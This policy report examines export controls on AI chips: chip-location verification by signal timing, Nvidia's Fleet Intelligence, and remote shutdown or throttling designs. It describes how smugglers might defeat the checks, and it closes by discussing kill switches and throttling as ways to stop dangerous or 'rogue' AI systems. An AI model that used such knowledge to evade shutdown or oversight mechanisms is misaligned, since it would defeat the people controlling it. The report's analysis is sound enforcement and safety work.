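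The proposed duty to report diversion has changed between versions of the bill. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025, would have required an export licence holder to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The June 2026 version would cover more situations, because a company might have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. That suits a system in which the main warning sign is a missing confirmation, and the text allows companies reasonable time to check or repair a faulty mechanism before reporting. However, under the June version the final rule only "may" include this duty, whereas in the March 2026 committee version, as Rehman quotes it, the final rule "includes" it.

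Another edit lets Commerce require less. The March version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires them "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report to Congress, so Commerce could recommend modest measures and then require nothing more. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

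Finally, Commerce would have to study improvements within two years, and then every year for three more. The study would cover the risk of new vulnerabilities and the likely cost to an attacker of defeating each method at scale. Commerce could then require improved mechanisms within two years of finishing a study. Rehman calculates that in the worst case the improved mechanisms might arrive about four years after enactment.

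### The kill-switch dispute

The opponents' fear of a kill switch fits the original Senate bill better than the later versions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law drew attention to the original bill's study of further mechanisms, which covered "workload verification methods" and methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them on exported chips. The bill could therefore have led to a kill switch, but Commerce could also have decided that none of the mechanisms was appropriate.

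Huizenga's drafts removed much of this risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated 15 July 2025, added the protective clause on kill switches and geofencing. By the end of August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) had removed the mentions of workloads and modified functionality from the study. The June 2026 version keeps the protective clause and changes "shall" to "may" in the power to impose further mechanisms.

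| Version | First mechanisms due | Further mechanisms | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Commerce must study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, and must require any mechanism it finds appropriate | No clause |
| House draft, August 2025 | One year | Commerce must study protection against tampering and any other method it chooses, and must require the improvements it identifies | Nothing requires Commerce to impose one |
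| House amendment, June 2026 | One year | Same study, but Commerce may decide whether to require improvements | Nothing directs Commerce to impose one |

None of these versions mandates a kill switch, and none of them forbids one.

The June version leaves one small opening for kill switches. Its protective clause limits only what the Act directs Commerce to do, while the power to require improved mechanisms is optional, so a future administration could argue that it was free to choose a kill switch under that power. The argument would be weak, because the improvements are supposed to help detect diversion, and a court would probably take the clause as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches. Congress could close the opening by replacing "construed to direct" with "construed to authorize".

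### The Act's progress

The bill had support from both parties from the start. Huizenga introduced the House version in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Super Micro indictment had come a week earlier. The Megaspeed case then revived interest in the autumn, after reports about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Foster said the scandal had increased support among colleagues.

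On 3 December 2026, shortly before Huang's hearing began, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, became the last leader to approve adding the Act to the defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. Eastland notes that the White House often lobbies for final changes at this stage, and the previous year it backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove another chip measure.

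Leaders expected to release the combined text within days but apparently had not published it by 5 December. Even minimal changes could matter, because much depends on words such as "may" and "direct".

### Chips that stay put and serve a forbidden user

A location check can correctly show where a rented chip is and still be useless to export enforcers, because it doesn't show who is using the chip. Suppose a Malaysian data centre legally buys a thousand H100s and rents them to a Chinese AI company over the internet. The chips would pass every location check because they never leave Malaysia.

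Chinese companies commonly rent AI chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them lawfully in these countries. A company with that option had little reason to smuggle, so stopping only smuggling might push more demand into renting.

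The November 2026 rule addresses this problem by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 H100s would reach the limit. Linked data centres that share work count together towards the limit.

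The rule still applies after the chips are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it later starts renting installed chips above the limit to a restricted company. Operators already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also applies when a data centre trains a model for such a company or supplies one to it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking.

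Enforcement depends on paperwork. Suppliers must ask a data centre who its customers are and who owns those customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A Chinese company could get around these checks by renting through a firm with a respectable-looking owner, or by splitting its work among unconnected data centres that each stay under the limit. Location checks would help only a little, by confirming that the chips are in the data centre whose customer list the supplier has seen.

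The rule may also face a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently assuming it needed one. BIS now contends that such rentals have been illegal since October 2023. Congress may settle the matter through the AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defence package. Eastland reports that the act has its own provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms.

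## How a chip's location is checked from a distance

Export enforcers need a location check that works even when a chip's owner is lying, and most of the usual ways of locating a device fail that test. GPS signals are easy to fake and, as AI Frontiers notes, often cannot get through a data centre's walls. Internet addresses are unreliable too. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which need a US licence for export to China, at what looked like Chinese internet addresses. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that a proxy, a computer that relays traffic, could make chips elsewhere appear to be in China. A smuggler could also use a proxy to make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore.

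Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that a chip's owner can't make a signal travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as much less precise than GPS but difficult to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export rules. Transformer reports that the method has already worked on H100s, in a demonstration that used servers from Google's cloud service.

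### From a reply time to a distance

On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China on shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Suppose a buyer in Singapore claims that servers like these have arrived and are running there. A check on one of the chips would go as follows:

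1. A "landmark" server at a known place in Singapore sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from that particular chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

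The number has to be new because otherwise the owner could record a reply and play it back later. The signature prevents another computer in Singapore from answering in the chip's place.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about two-thirds of that, 200 km, in the glass of an optical fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

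maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply that takes 5 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is within 500 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply. The 5-millisecond reply rules out Shanghai, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 500 km. This is precise enough to enforce a rule against sending chips to China, but not a licence that names a single building.

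In practice the circle is larger than the chip's actual distance requires, because cables don't run straight, routers add delays, and every millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature adds another 100 km to the radius. To place a chip within 50 km, the whole exchange would have to finish in half a millisecond, so the server would have to be in or near the same city as the chip.

Precision matters most near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to confirm that the chip was still in Vietnam. This is one reason *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends dense networks of landmark servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

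### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

An owner can always slow a reply, for example by sending it on a long detour. If a chip in Singapore takes 60 milliseconds to answer, the reply shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the server, so the check fails to confirm the chip's location but doesn't confirm a false one.

Making a chip look nearer is much harder. A smuggler could put a helper computer in Singapore to receive the challenge almost at once, but the helper doesn't have the chip's key. It would have to forward the challenge to Shanghai and get the signature back, a round trip of at least 38 milliseconds.

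Avellar and Grunewald warn, however, that smugglers could make a chip appear to be somewhere else by shortening reply times with "dark fibre" (private cable that carries no public traffic) or other fast connections. This could work if the server calculates distance using the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which is slower than the physical limit, because an unusually direct cable could exceed that speed. It would not work with any normal fibre if the calculation used 200 km per millisecond.

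Microwave links and hollow fibres are faster still, because their signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious operator would therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. The 5-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 750 km of Singapore. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply, so Shanghai would still be ruled out, though by a smaller margin.

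### Why several servers are better than one

Each server gives one circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose the chip takes 5 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server and 2 milliseconds to answer one in Kuala Lumpur. It must then be within 200 km of Kuala Lumpur, which rules out Singapore, about 300 km away. Each server can also repeat its challenge many times and keep the fastest reply, since network congestion only adds time.

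*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related approach that turns each delay into an estimate of distance and then triangulates. This gives a more precise location when the owner is honest, but a dishonest owner could shift the estimate by delaying some replies and not others. Using each delay only to set a maximum distance avoids this problem, because the overlap of the circles always contains the chip, however much delay the owner adds.

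### What the proof depends on

The method depends on the chip's key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could use it to sign challenges while the chip worked in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint instead. The fingerprint comes from measurable differences between individual chips, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on another way of locating chips. Tee and Happel's prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. It is unclear whether this would work across hundreds of thousands of chips, or against someone trying to imitate one.

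The check also depends on the landmark servers reporting true times, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that someone who controlled a server could report false ones. Adding servers does not automatically solve this. If a captured server in Singapore falsely reported fast replies from a chip in Shanghai, an uncompromised server in Tokyo would not reveal the fraud, because the smuggler could delay the chip's replies to Tokyo until they were consistent with Singapore. An uncompromised second server in Singapore would reveal it, because that server would never receive a fast reply. A careful system would therefore require fast replies to at least two nearby servers run by different organisations.

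The reliability of the check also depends on whether the chip or a landmark server does the timing. In some designs, the chip measures how quickly well-known servers answer and works out its own location. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the owner of a private data centre could defeat this by setting up fake copies of those servers beside the chip. Best's remedy is for the servers, as well as the chip, to prove their identity. Fake servers don't help the owner when a landmark server does the timing.

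### What a missing reply means

The method only works when the chip responds, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, as Avellar and Grunewald note. One missing response is weak evidence of smuggling, because the chip could also be broken or behind a misconfigured firewall. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when hundreds of chips from one delivery fail to respond for months.

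Investigators could follow up without visiting. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Even a small sample can reveal missing chips. If a tenth of an owner's chips have disappeared, a request for 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so an occasional request would not disrupt them much.

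A signed reply can also make a physical inspection harder to fool. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers while the real servers were already in China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors have the chips switched on and verify each chip's identity from a cryptographically signed reply, which a replica could not produce.

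### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment of these methods for export enforcement is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. *Tracking AI Chips* treats the diversion of chips to China as beyond dispute, but says that nobody knows the exact volume. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner cites one estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 together, well above CNAS's central estimate of 140,000 for 2024.

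CSET compared timed signals with physical inspections, other ways of locating a device, inventory software, inspections of chips that owners send in by post, and inspections by video. It used four criteria:

- **verifiability**, roughly whether an outsider can confirm the result;
- **accuracy**, or how closely the method places the chip;
- **security**, or how well it resists cheating;
- **repeatability**, or how easily the check can take place again.

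Timed signals and physical inspections were judged the most feasible methods. CSET recommends using them together, with a centralised system of timed signals producing leads for inspectors to investigate. Inspections cost more, and the difference grows as customers install more chips.

Avellar and Grunewald reach similar conclusions but are more favourable to having owners send in chips:

| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | How intrusive they consider it | CSET's view |
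|---|---|---|---|
| Timed signals | High | Not invasive | Recommended |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Recommended for following up leads |
| Chips sent in for inspection | High | Relatively invasive | Less robust than timed signals |
| Video inspections | Medium | Relatively invasive | Less robust than timed signals |

These judgements may be compatible, because sending in chips works well for testing one suspicious customer but would be a clumsy way to check every chip every week.

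On cost, CSET concludes that a timed-signal system would be feasible but "non-trivial". IAPS's earlier estimate, which Avellar and Grunewald repeat, was under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip each year, which is tiny for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate excludes the inspectors who would investigate missing replies, and they could easily cost more than the servers.

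CSET expects location checks to generate useful leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it stresses that the checks have significant shortcomings that limit their effectiveness and net value, and that these shortcomings have received too little attention. This is a much more cautious case than the technology's supporters in Congress usually make. CSET's caution fits the weaknesses described by Avellar and Grunewald and by Tee and Happel, since a smuggler can keep a chip offline and a very capable smuggler might extract the chip's key.

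For these reasons, CSET advises regulators to let each company choose its own method during a testing period, after which BIS could require the best methods or keep the choice open. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act allows similar flexibility by listing several acceptable methods.

CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting any that are elsewhere, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Otherwise, a smuggler could exploit each resale, because the seller would no longer be responsible for the chip and the buyer might not exist.

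CSET recommends that an outside organisation certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would give the job to chip manufacturers, which would be quicker because they already have the keys and the technical knowledge. CSET's concern is reasonable, though, because a chipmaker that finds a large diversion may lose a large customer. In October 2026 Nvidia was still describing smuggling as a "nonfactor", according to The Vanguard USA. An outside operator would have less reason to overlook diversions, as long as the chipmakers did not choose and pay it.

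### How Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia runs the servers for Fleet Intelligence, the largest system now in use. The operator of a data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on the servers that contain the chips. The agent collects telemetry (readings of power, temperature, memory errors, network connections and how busy each chip is) and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia, the agent is read-only, and anyone can inspect its source code. Operators can also save a sample of its output to see what it collects. They view the results on a free online dashboard.

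Fleet Intelligence also performs attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity and software, every day or on request, and its dashboard shows whether each chip passed. It offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without attestation.

Without attestation, the reports about a Hopper chip come from software on a computer that the owner controls, which is a serious gap for export enforcement. A dishonest owner could alter the open-source agent and invent readings for chips that had left the building. The lack of attestation seems to come from the service rather than the hardware, because H100s can perform attestation for other purposes.

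It is also unclear how the service establishes location. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said the feature would use communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. Nvidia's technical description from May 2026 covers attestation and health checks but not a timing procedure. It says the dashboard groups machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location into "compute zones". If the operator merely declares those locations, they prove very little. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has still not said exactly how it will check location during audits.

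### From an optional tool to a requirement

NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service and said that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had demonstrated the location feature privately but not yet released it. The full service became generally available in May 2026.

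The first known requirement to enrol came in early November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. A company could refuse, but it would go without the endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips that partners get. Enrolment remained optional for other customers, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from all those who enrolled.

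On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. It also said it would keep visiting customers after delivery, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved for chips. He was more worried that the wider export rules were "vilifying an entire region". According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts.

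Fleet Intelligence already covers 100,000 or more GPUs. That is a large trial, but it is less than a quarter of Tavenner's estimate of the number smuggled in two years. Most of the covered chips presumably belong to customers who signed up voluntarily and had little to hide. The new requirement will be a better test because it applies to some customers who may not want Nvidia to know where their chips are.

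### What an attacker would gain

Opponents of location checks say the checks create a new target for hackers. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that any tracking system would immediately become a cybersecurity weakness and could reveal the location of sensitive sites. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", unlike systems that can shut chips down.

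Burga and Hoefer both overstate their cases. Burga is right about the chip itself, because a chip that can already sign attestation reports loses little security by signing one more random number. But the checks also need servers, a database and usually some extra software, all of which attackers can target. Hoefer is right about the database, but the claim that proxies can easily redirect location pings is weaker, because a proxy adds delay and cannot make a distant chip look near.

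An attacker who took control of the landmark servers could falsify the results. A smuggler might do this to hide diverted chips, while a hostile government might make an honest company's chips appear to be missing so that the company loses its supplier. The attacker would not obtain the chips' keys, since a server needs only public numbers to check signatures, and could not stop a chip or read its data. Investigators could also discover the fraud by visiting the building where the chips are supposed to be. False results would do more damage if a failed check automatically cut off a customer, which is a good reason to have a person decide on any penalty.

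An attacker who stole the location database would have a list of sites, with the number and type of chips at each. A spy could use it to find a secret government facility or pick out the most valuable buildings to sabotage. Many large data centres are easy to find anyway, so the list would matter most for the few that their owners are trying to hide.

Fleet Intelligence's telemetry reveals more than a chip's location. Power and usage readings could show when a company was training a model, and firmware versions could show which machines still had a known flaw. Lava found that some operators had left DCGM Exporter, a different Nvidia monitoring tool, open to the internet. It could see the exact models and unique identifiers of more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations worldwide, and how busy they were. Lava had also found a flaw in the tool that let outsiders crash the monitoring.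 Nvidia has since fixed it. That leak came from careless operators, but someone who broke into a central service could collect similar data on every customer at once.

Even with all of this data, the attacker could not switch off a chip, falsify its calculations or copy a model, because the agent sends readings out and accepts no commands to change the machine. This is the main security advantage of read-only access, but a malicious update could remove it by running code on customers' servers with the agent's permissions. Operators can reduce this risk by limiting those permissions and reviewing the public source code of each new version before installing it.

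The data is easier to limit. An export enforcer needs to know a chip's identity, when it last responded and whether it was in an allowed area, but not its temperature, its error logs or how heavily it was used. A system that kept only those three facts would expose much less if somebody stole its data. Fleet Intelligence collects more because Nvidia built it to help operators manage their machines, and a mandatory version could leave out most of the extra data.

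A ping check that needed new firmware would carry a different risk, because a firmware mistake can affect the chip itself. Reusing the chip's existing attestation function would avoid most of the new code, but it might be slow. If a chip took 20 milliseconds to prepare its report, that delay alone would add 2,000 km to the circle's radius. Avellar and Grunewald propose a small firmware addition with its own key and a limited connection to the rest of the chip. This design could respond faster, but outside experts should examine the code before it becomes compulsory.

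## How a chip could be disabled from a distance

An enforcement agency that learns that a thousand chips are missing can send inspectors or cut off the buyer's supply, but the chips will keep working for whoever has them. Some officials and researchers therefore want a way to disable the chips remotely. Sharma (2026), in the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, notes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation. Chips can already shut down automatically when they overheat, but it is difficult to let someone far away trigger a shutdown against the owner's wishes.

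### An "off" command or an expiring licence

The obvious way to disable a chip remotely is for an authority to send that particular chip a signed shutdown command over the internet. The chip checks the signature and shuts down. This could work within seconds in a data centre that is online and whose operator cooperates, but a smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet or filter out the command. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody has a reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place.

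An expiring licence avoids this problem. The chip can do a limited amount of work, then stops unless the authority signs a new licence. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must keep holding to stop the brakes from coming on. The authority can disable the chip by refusing the next renewal, without finding the chip or sending it anything. A smuggler gains nothing by isolating the chip, because it still stops when the licence runs out.

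Refusing to renew a chip's licence disables the chip only when the current licence expires. A chip with a week left will run for another week, whatever it is doing. Shorter licences reduce this delay but make honest owners more dependent on the licensing office.

The authority also needs to know where the chips are so that it can tell which renewals to refuse. A licence is a small file, so a front company in Singapore could apply for one every month and email it to Shanghai. The authority would keep approving the applications until a location check or an inspection revealed that the chips had left Singapore.

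### Offline licensing through firmware

The quickest way to introduce expiring licences would be a firmware update. Petrie (2024) designed a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, building on earlier proposals from the think tanks CNAS and RAND. The method is called "offline licensing" because the chip needs no internet connection. An owner could request licences by email and carry them to an isolated machine.

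Each licence names one chip, has its own serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last a typical data-centre GPU about a week. The chip would use its licences as follows:

1. When it starts, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names the right chip, has the regulator's signature and has a higher serial number than any licence it has already used.
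3. If so, it records the serial number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and begins work.
4. It counts down the cycles as it runs. At zero it stops and looks for another licence, and it refuses to compute anything until it has one.

The chip needs secure boot, rollback protection and some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has all of these, but they don't show how much of the protected memory is free. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be free. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 free bits that works for five years would need licences that lasted at least 18 days. Switching off the chip also cancels the rest of the current licence, so frequent restarts would use up the bits sooner.

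Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and a year to reach customers. The work would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip wouldn't have to work out what kind of program it was running. Two years after Petrie's estimate, Ansari still described licence checks that build on chips' existing security features as "near-term", meaning they need more engineering but no fundamental research. A version that could resist a hostile government would need research as well.

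Chips already sold are a bigger problem than these estimates suggest, because their owners would have to install the update. Petrie proposes requiring the update by law where possible, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy access to future chips. A cloud company that wants next year's chips would probably comply, but someone in Shanghai with smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and a strong reason to keep the old firmware. Offline licensing would therefore be effective mainly on chips that leave the factory with it.

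It would also be vulnerable to an attacker with physical access, since the whole chip depends on a few protections designed for other purposes. Petrie accepts this, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That could be enough to make smuggling unprofitable, but not to stop a government that badly wanted a few hundred chips.

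### Petrie's embedded off-switch

Petrie's later design deals with physical attacks by repeating the licence check thousands of times in the silicon. Small circuits called security blocks would sit all over the chip. Each would control something simple but essential, such as addition or the routing of data, and would work independently of the others:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to the authority.
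2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature using a public number fixed in its wiring, then adds to its allowance.
4. It subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it permits. At zero, it stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that thieves unplug will have none when they turn it back on. Owners also can't stockpile licences, as they might with the firmware version, because nobody can sign a reply to a random number that the block hasn't generated yet.

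Attackers usually need to find only one weakness, but to unlock a chip with Petrie's design they would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the functions those blocks control, then do the same to the next chip. Petrie also suggests mixing several types of block that rely on different cryptography, or on none, so that a single discovery would not defeat them all. The main aim is to prevent a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a national government that has the chips in its own laboratories, but no working chip exists on which to test whether the design meets either goal.

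The blocks would take up very little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random-number generator adds very few. Petrie puts the total at under 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

The random numbers have to be long enough that they practically never repeat, since a repeat would let an owner reuse an old licence. Petrie makes them 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities, and estimates in a footnote how many licences the authority might already have issued:

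1,000 blocks per chip × 1 million chips × 2 licences per day × 365 days × 5 years

The footnote gives 36 trillion, but these factors multiply to 3.65 trillion. The higher figure would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The conclusion holds with either total, because the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup> with the correct total and 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> with Petrie's.

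Under the same assumptions, the authority would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second, and ten times as many if each chip had 10,000 blocks. Computers can manage that, but the signing keys would be in constant use instead of locked in a vault, so their theft or loss would be harder to prevent.

Owners would face drawbacks too, because every renewal sends data out of the building, which may worry the operators of isolated data centres. Petrie estimates the amount at about 10 kilobytes. That is roughly right for 1,000 blocks, but 10,000 random numbers of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kilobytes per chip.

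Having so many blocks also creates more chances for failure. If each block failed to renew once in a million attempts, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a failure in about 1 percent of its renewals, or roughly every 50 days at two renewals a day. Trying again would fix a passing error but not a design flaw in the silicon, which would affect every chip of that model. Petrie replies that chipmakers already manage this risk for the many other ready-made circuits in their chips.

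### Slowing a chip down by degrees

A full shutdown also stops any harmless work on the same chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) therefore proposes circuits that would slow AI programs by a chosen amount. The paper focuses less on smuggling than on AI models that behave dangerously or people who misuse them. Slowing a model would give people time to investigate. If the operator switched to a simpler model to regain speed, that would also reduce the danger.

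AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Ma and Forzani restrict the chip's memory rather than its calculating circuits. Their four controls can shrink the cache (a store of fast memory on the chip), delay its responses, limit how often it responds, or restrict access to the small memories beside the processing cores.

A language model works in two phases, and the controls affect them differently. In the "prefill" phase, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, and in the "decode" phase, it produces the answer piece by piece. On a simulated A100, an older Nvidia chip, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prefill by 80 percent and decode by 3 percent. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed decode by 80 percent and prefill by 3 percent. A regulator who wanted to slow both phases would need at least two of the controls.

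The simulation also covered six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. The controls mostly slowed these much less than language models, although restricting the memories beside the cores hurt one scientific program's performance. Switching off some of the cores, however, slowed nearly everything. None of the controls would need much more than 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a trivial number on a modern chip.

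The slowest control needed about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect. At the clock speed Ma and Forzani give, 1.41 billion cycles a second, that is about 57 microseconds. They mistakenly convert it to about 50 milliseconds, though even that would be quick enough.

These results are promising but narrow. They come from a simulator, and the AI programs tested were all running models that had already been trained, so the effect on training is unknown. Ma and Forzani also leave open how to decide that a model has become dangerous. They suggest either a detector on the chip, which would need advances in understanding what models are doing, or a signed trigger from a trusted authority. The trigger is a form of "off" command, so it would have the same trouble reaching an offline chip.

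An expiring licence could solve that problem by making slow operation the default. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which a chip would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance once its licence lapsed. A day's work would then take more than three months, but the owner could still use the chip to diagnose a fault. Intel On Demand, a commercial parallel, unlocks some processor features only for customers who have paid for them.

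### How long new silicon would take

The three designs are at different stages, and only the firmware version could reach chips that customers already own.

| Design | What exists today | What it still needs | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A firmware design; suitable security features on the H100, according to public documents | About a year of work, by Petrie's estimate | Covered only if owners install the update |
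| Embedded off-switch | A circuit design on paper | A new generation of chips | Not covered |
| Throttling by degrees | Tests on a simulated A100 | A new generation of chips and a way to decide when to throttle | Not covered |

Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into the silicon would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne's estimate for similar hardware is slightly more optimistic, at 3.7 to 7.9 years.

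Older chips would keep running without a licence during this period and afterwards. They might become more valuable to smugglers because they would be the last good chips that nobody could turn off. Their importance would fade as newer chips provided most of the world's computing power. Licensing would therefore eventually matter for the largest AI projects, but it might never cover small ones.

### Who wants these powers

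The simplest use of an expiring licence is to enforce export controls by making stolen and diverted chips worthless. A buyer in China would pay much less for an H100 that might stop working within weeks, so the licence could deter smuggling even if some chips still got through. Petrie suggests that chipmakers might also gain if governments let them sell licensed chips to customers the rules now exclude. Another version, region locking, would disable a chip whose location could not be verified. It would respond faster than a person could, but a broken network connection might be enough to disable an honest owner's chips.

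Other supporters want a kill switch for emergencies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares it to the systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act is meant for such emergencies. It exempts incidents that happen during deliberate safety testing (James, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, 2026). On 18 September 2026, California's governor told a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026). Companies could comply with such measures without special chips.

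An off-switch in the chip might help if a company refused an order or lost control of its own systems. Cutting the electricity is less dependable than it sounds. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it at short notice, and that backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. An off-switch in the chip would work even with backup power.

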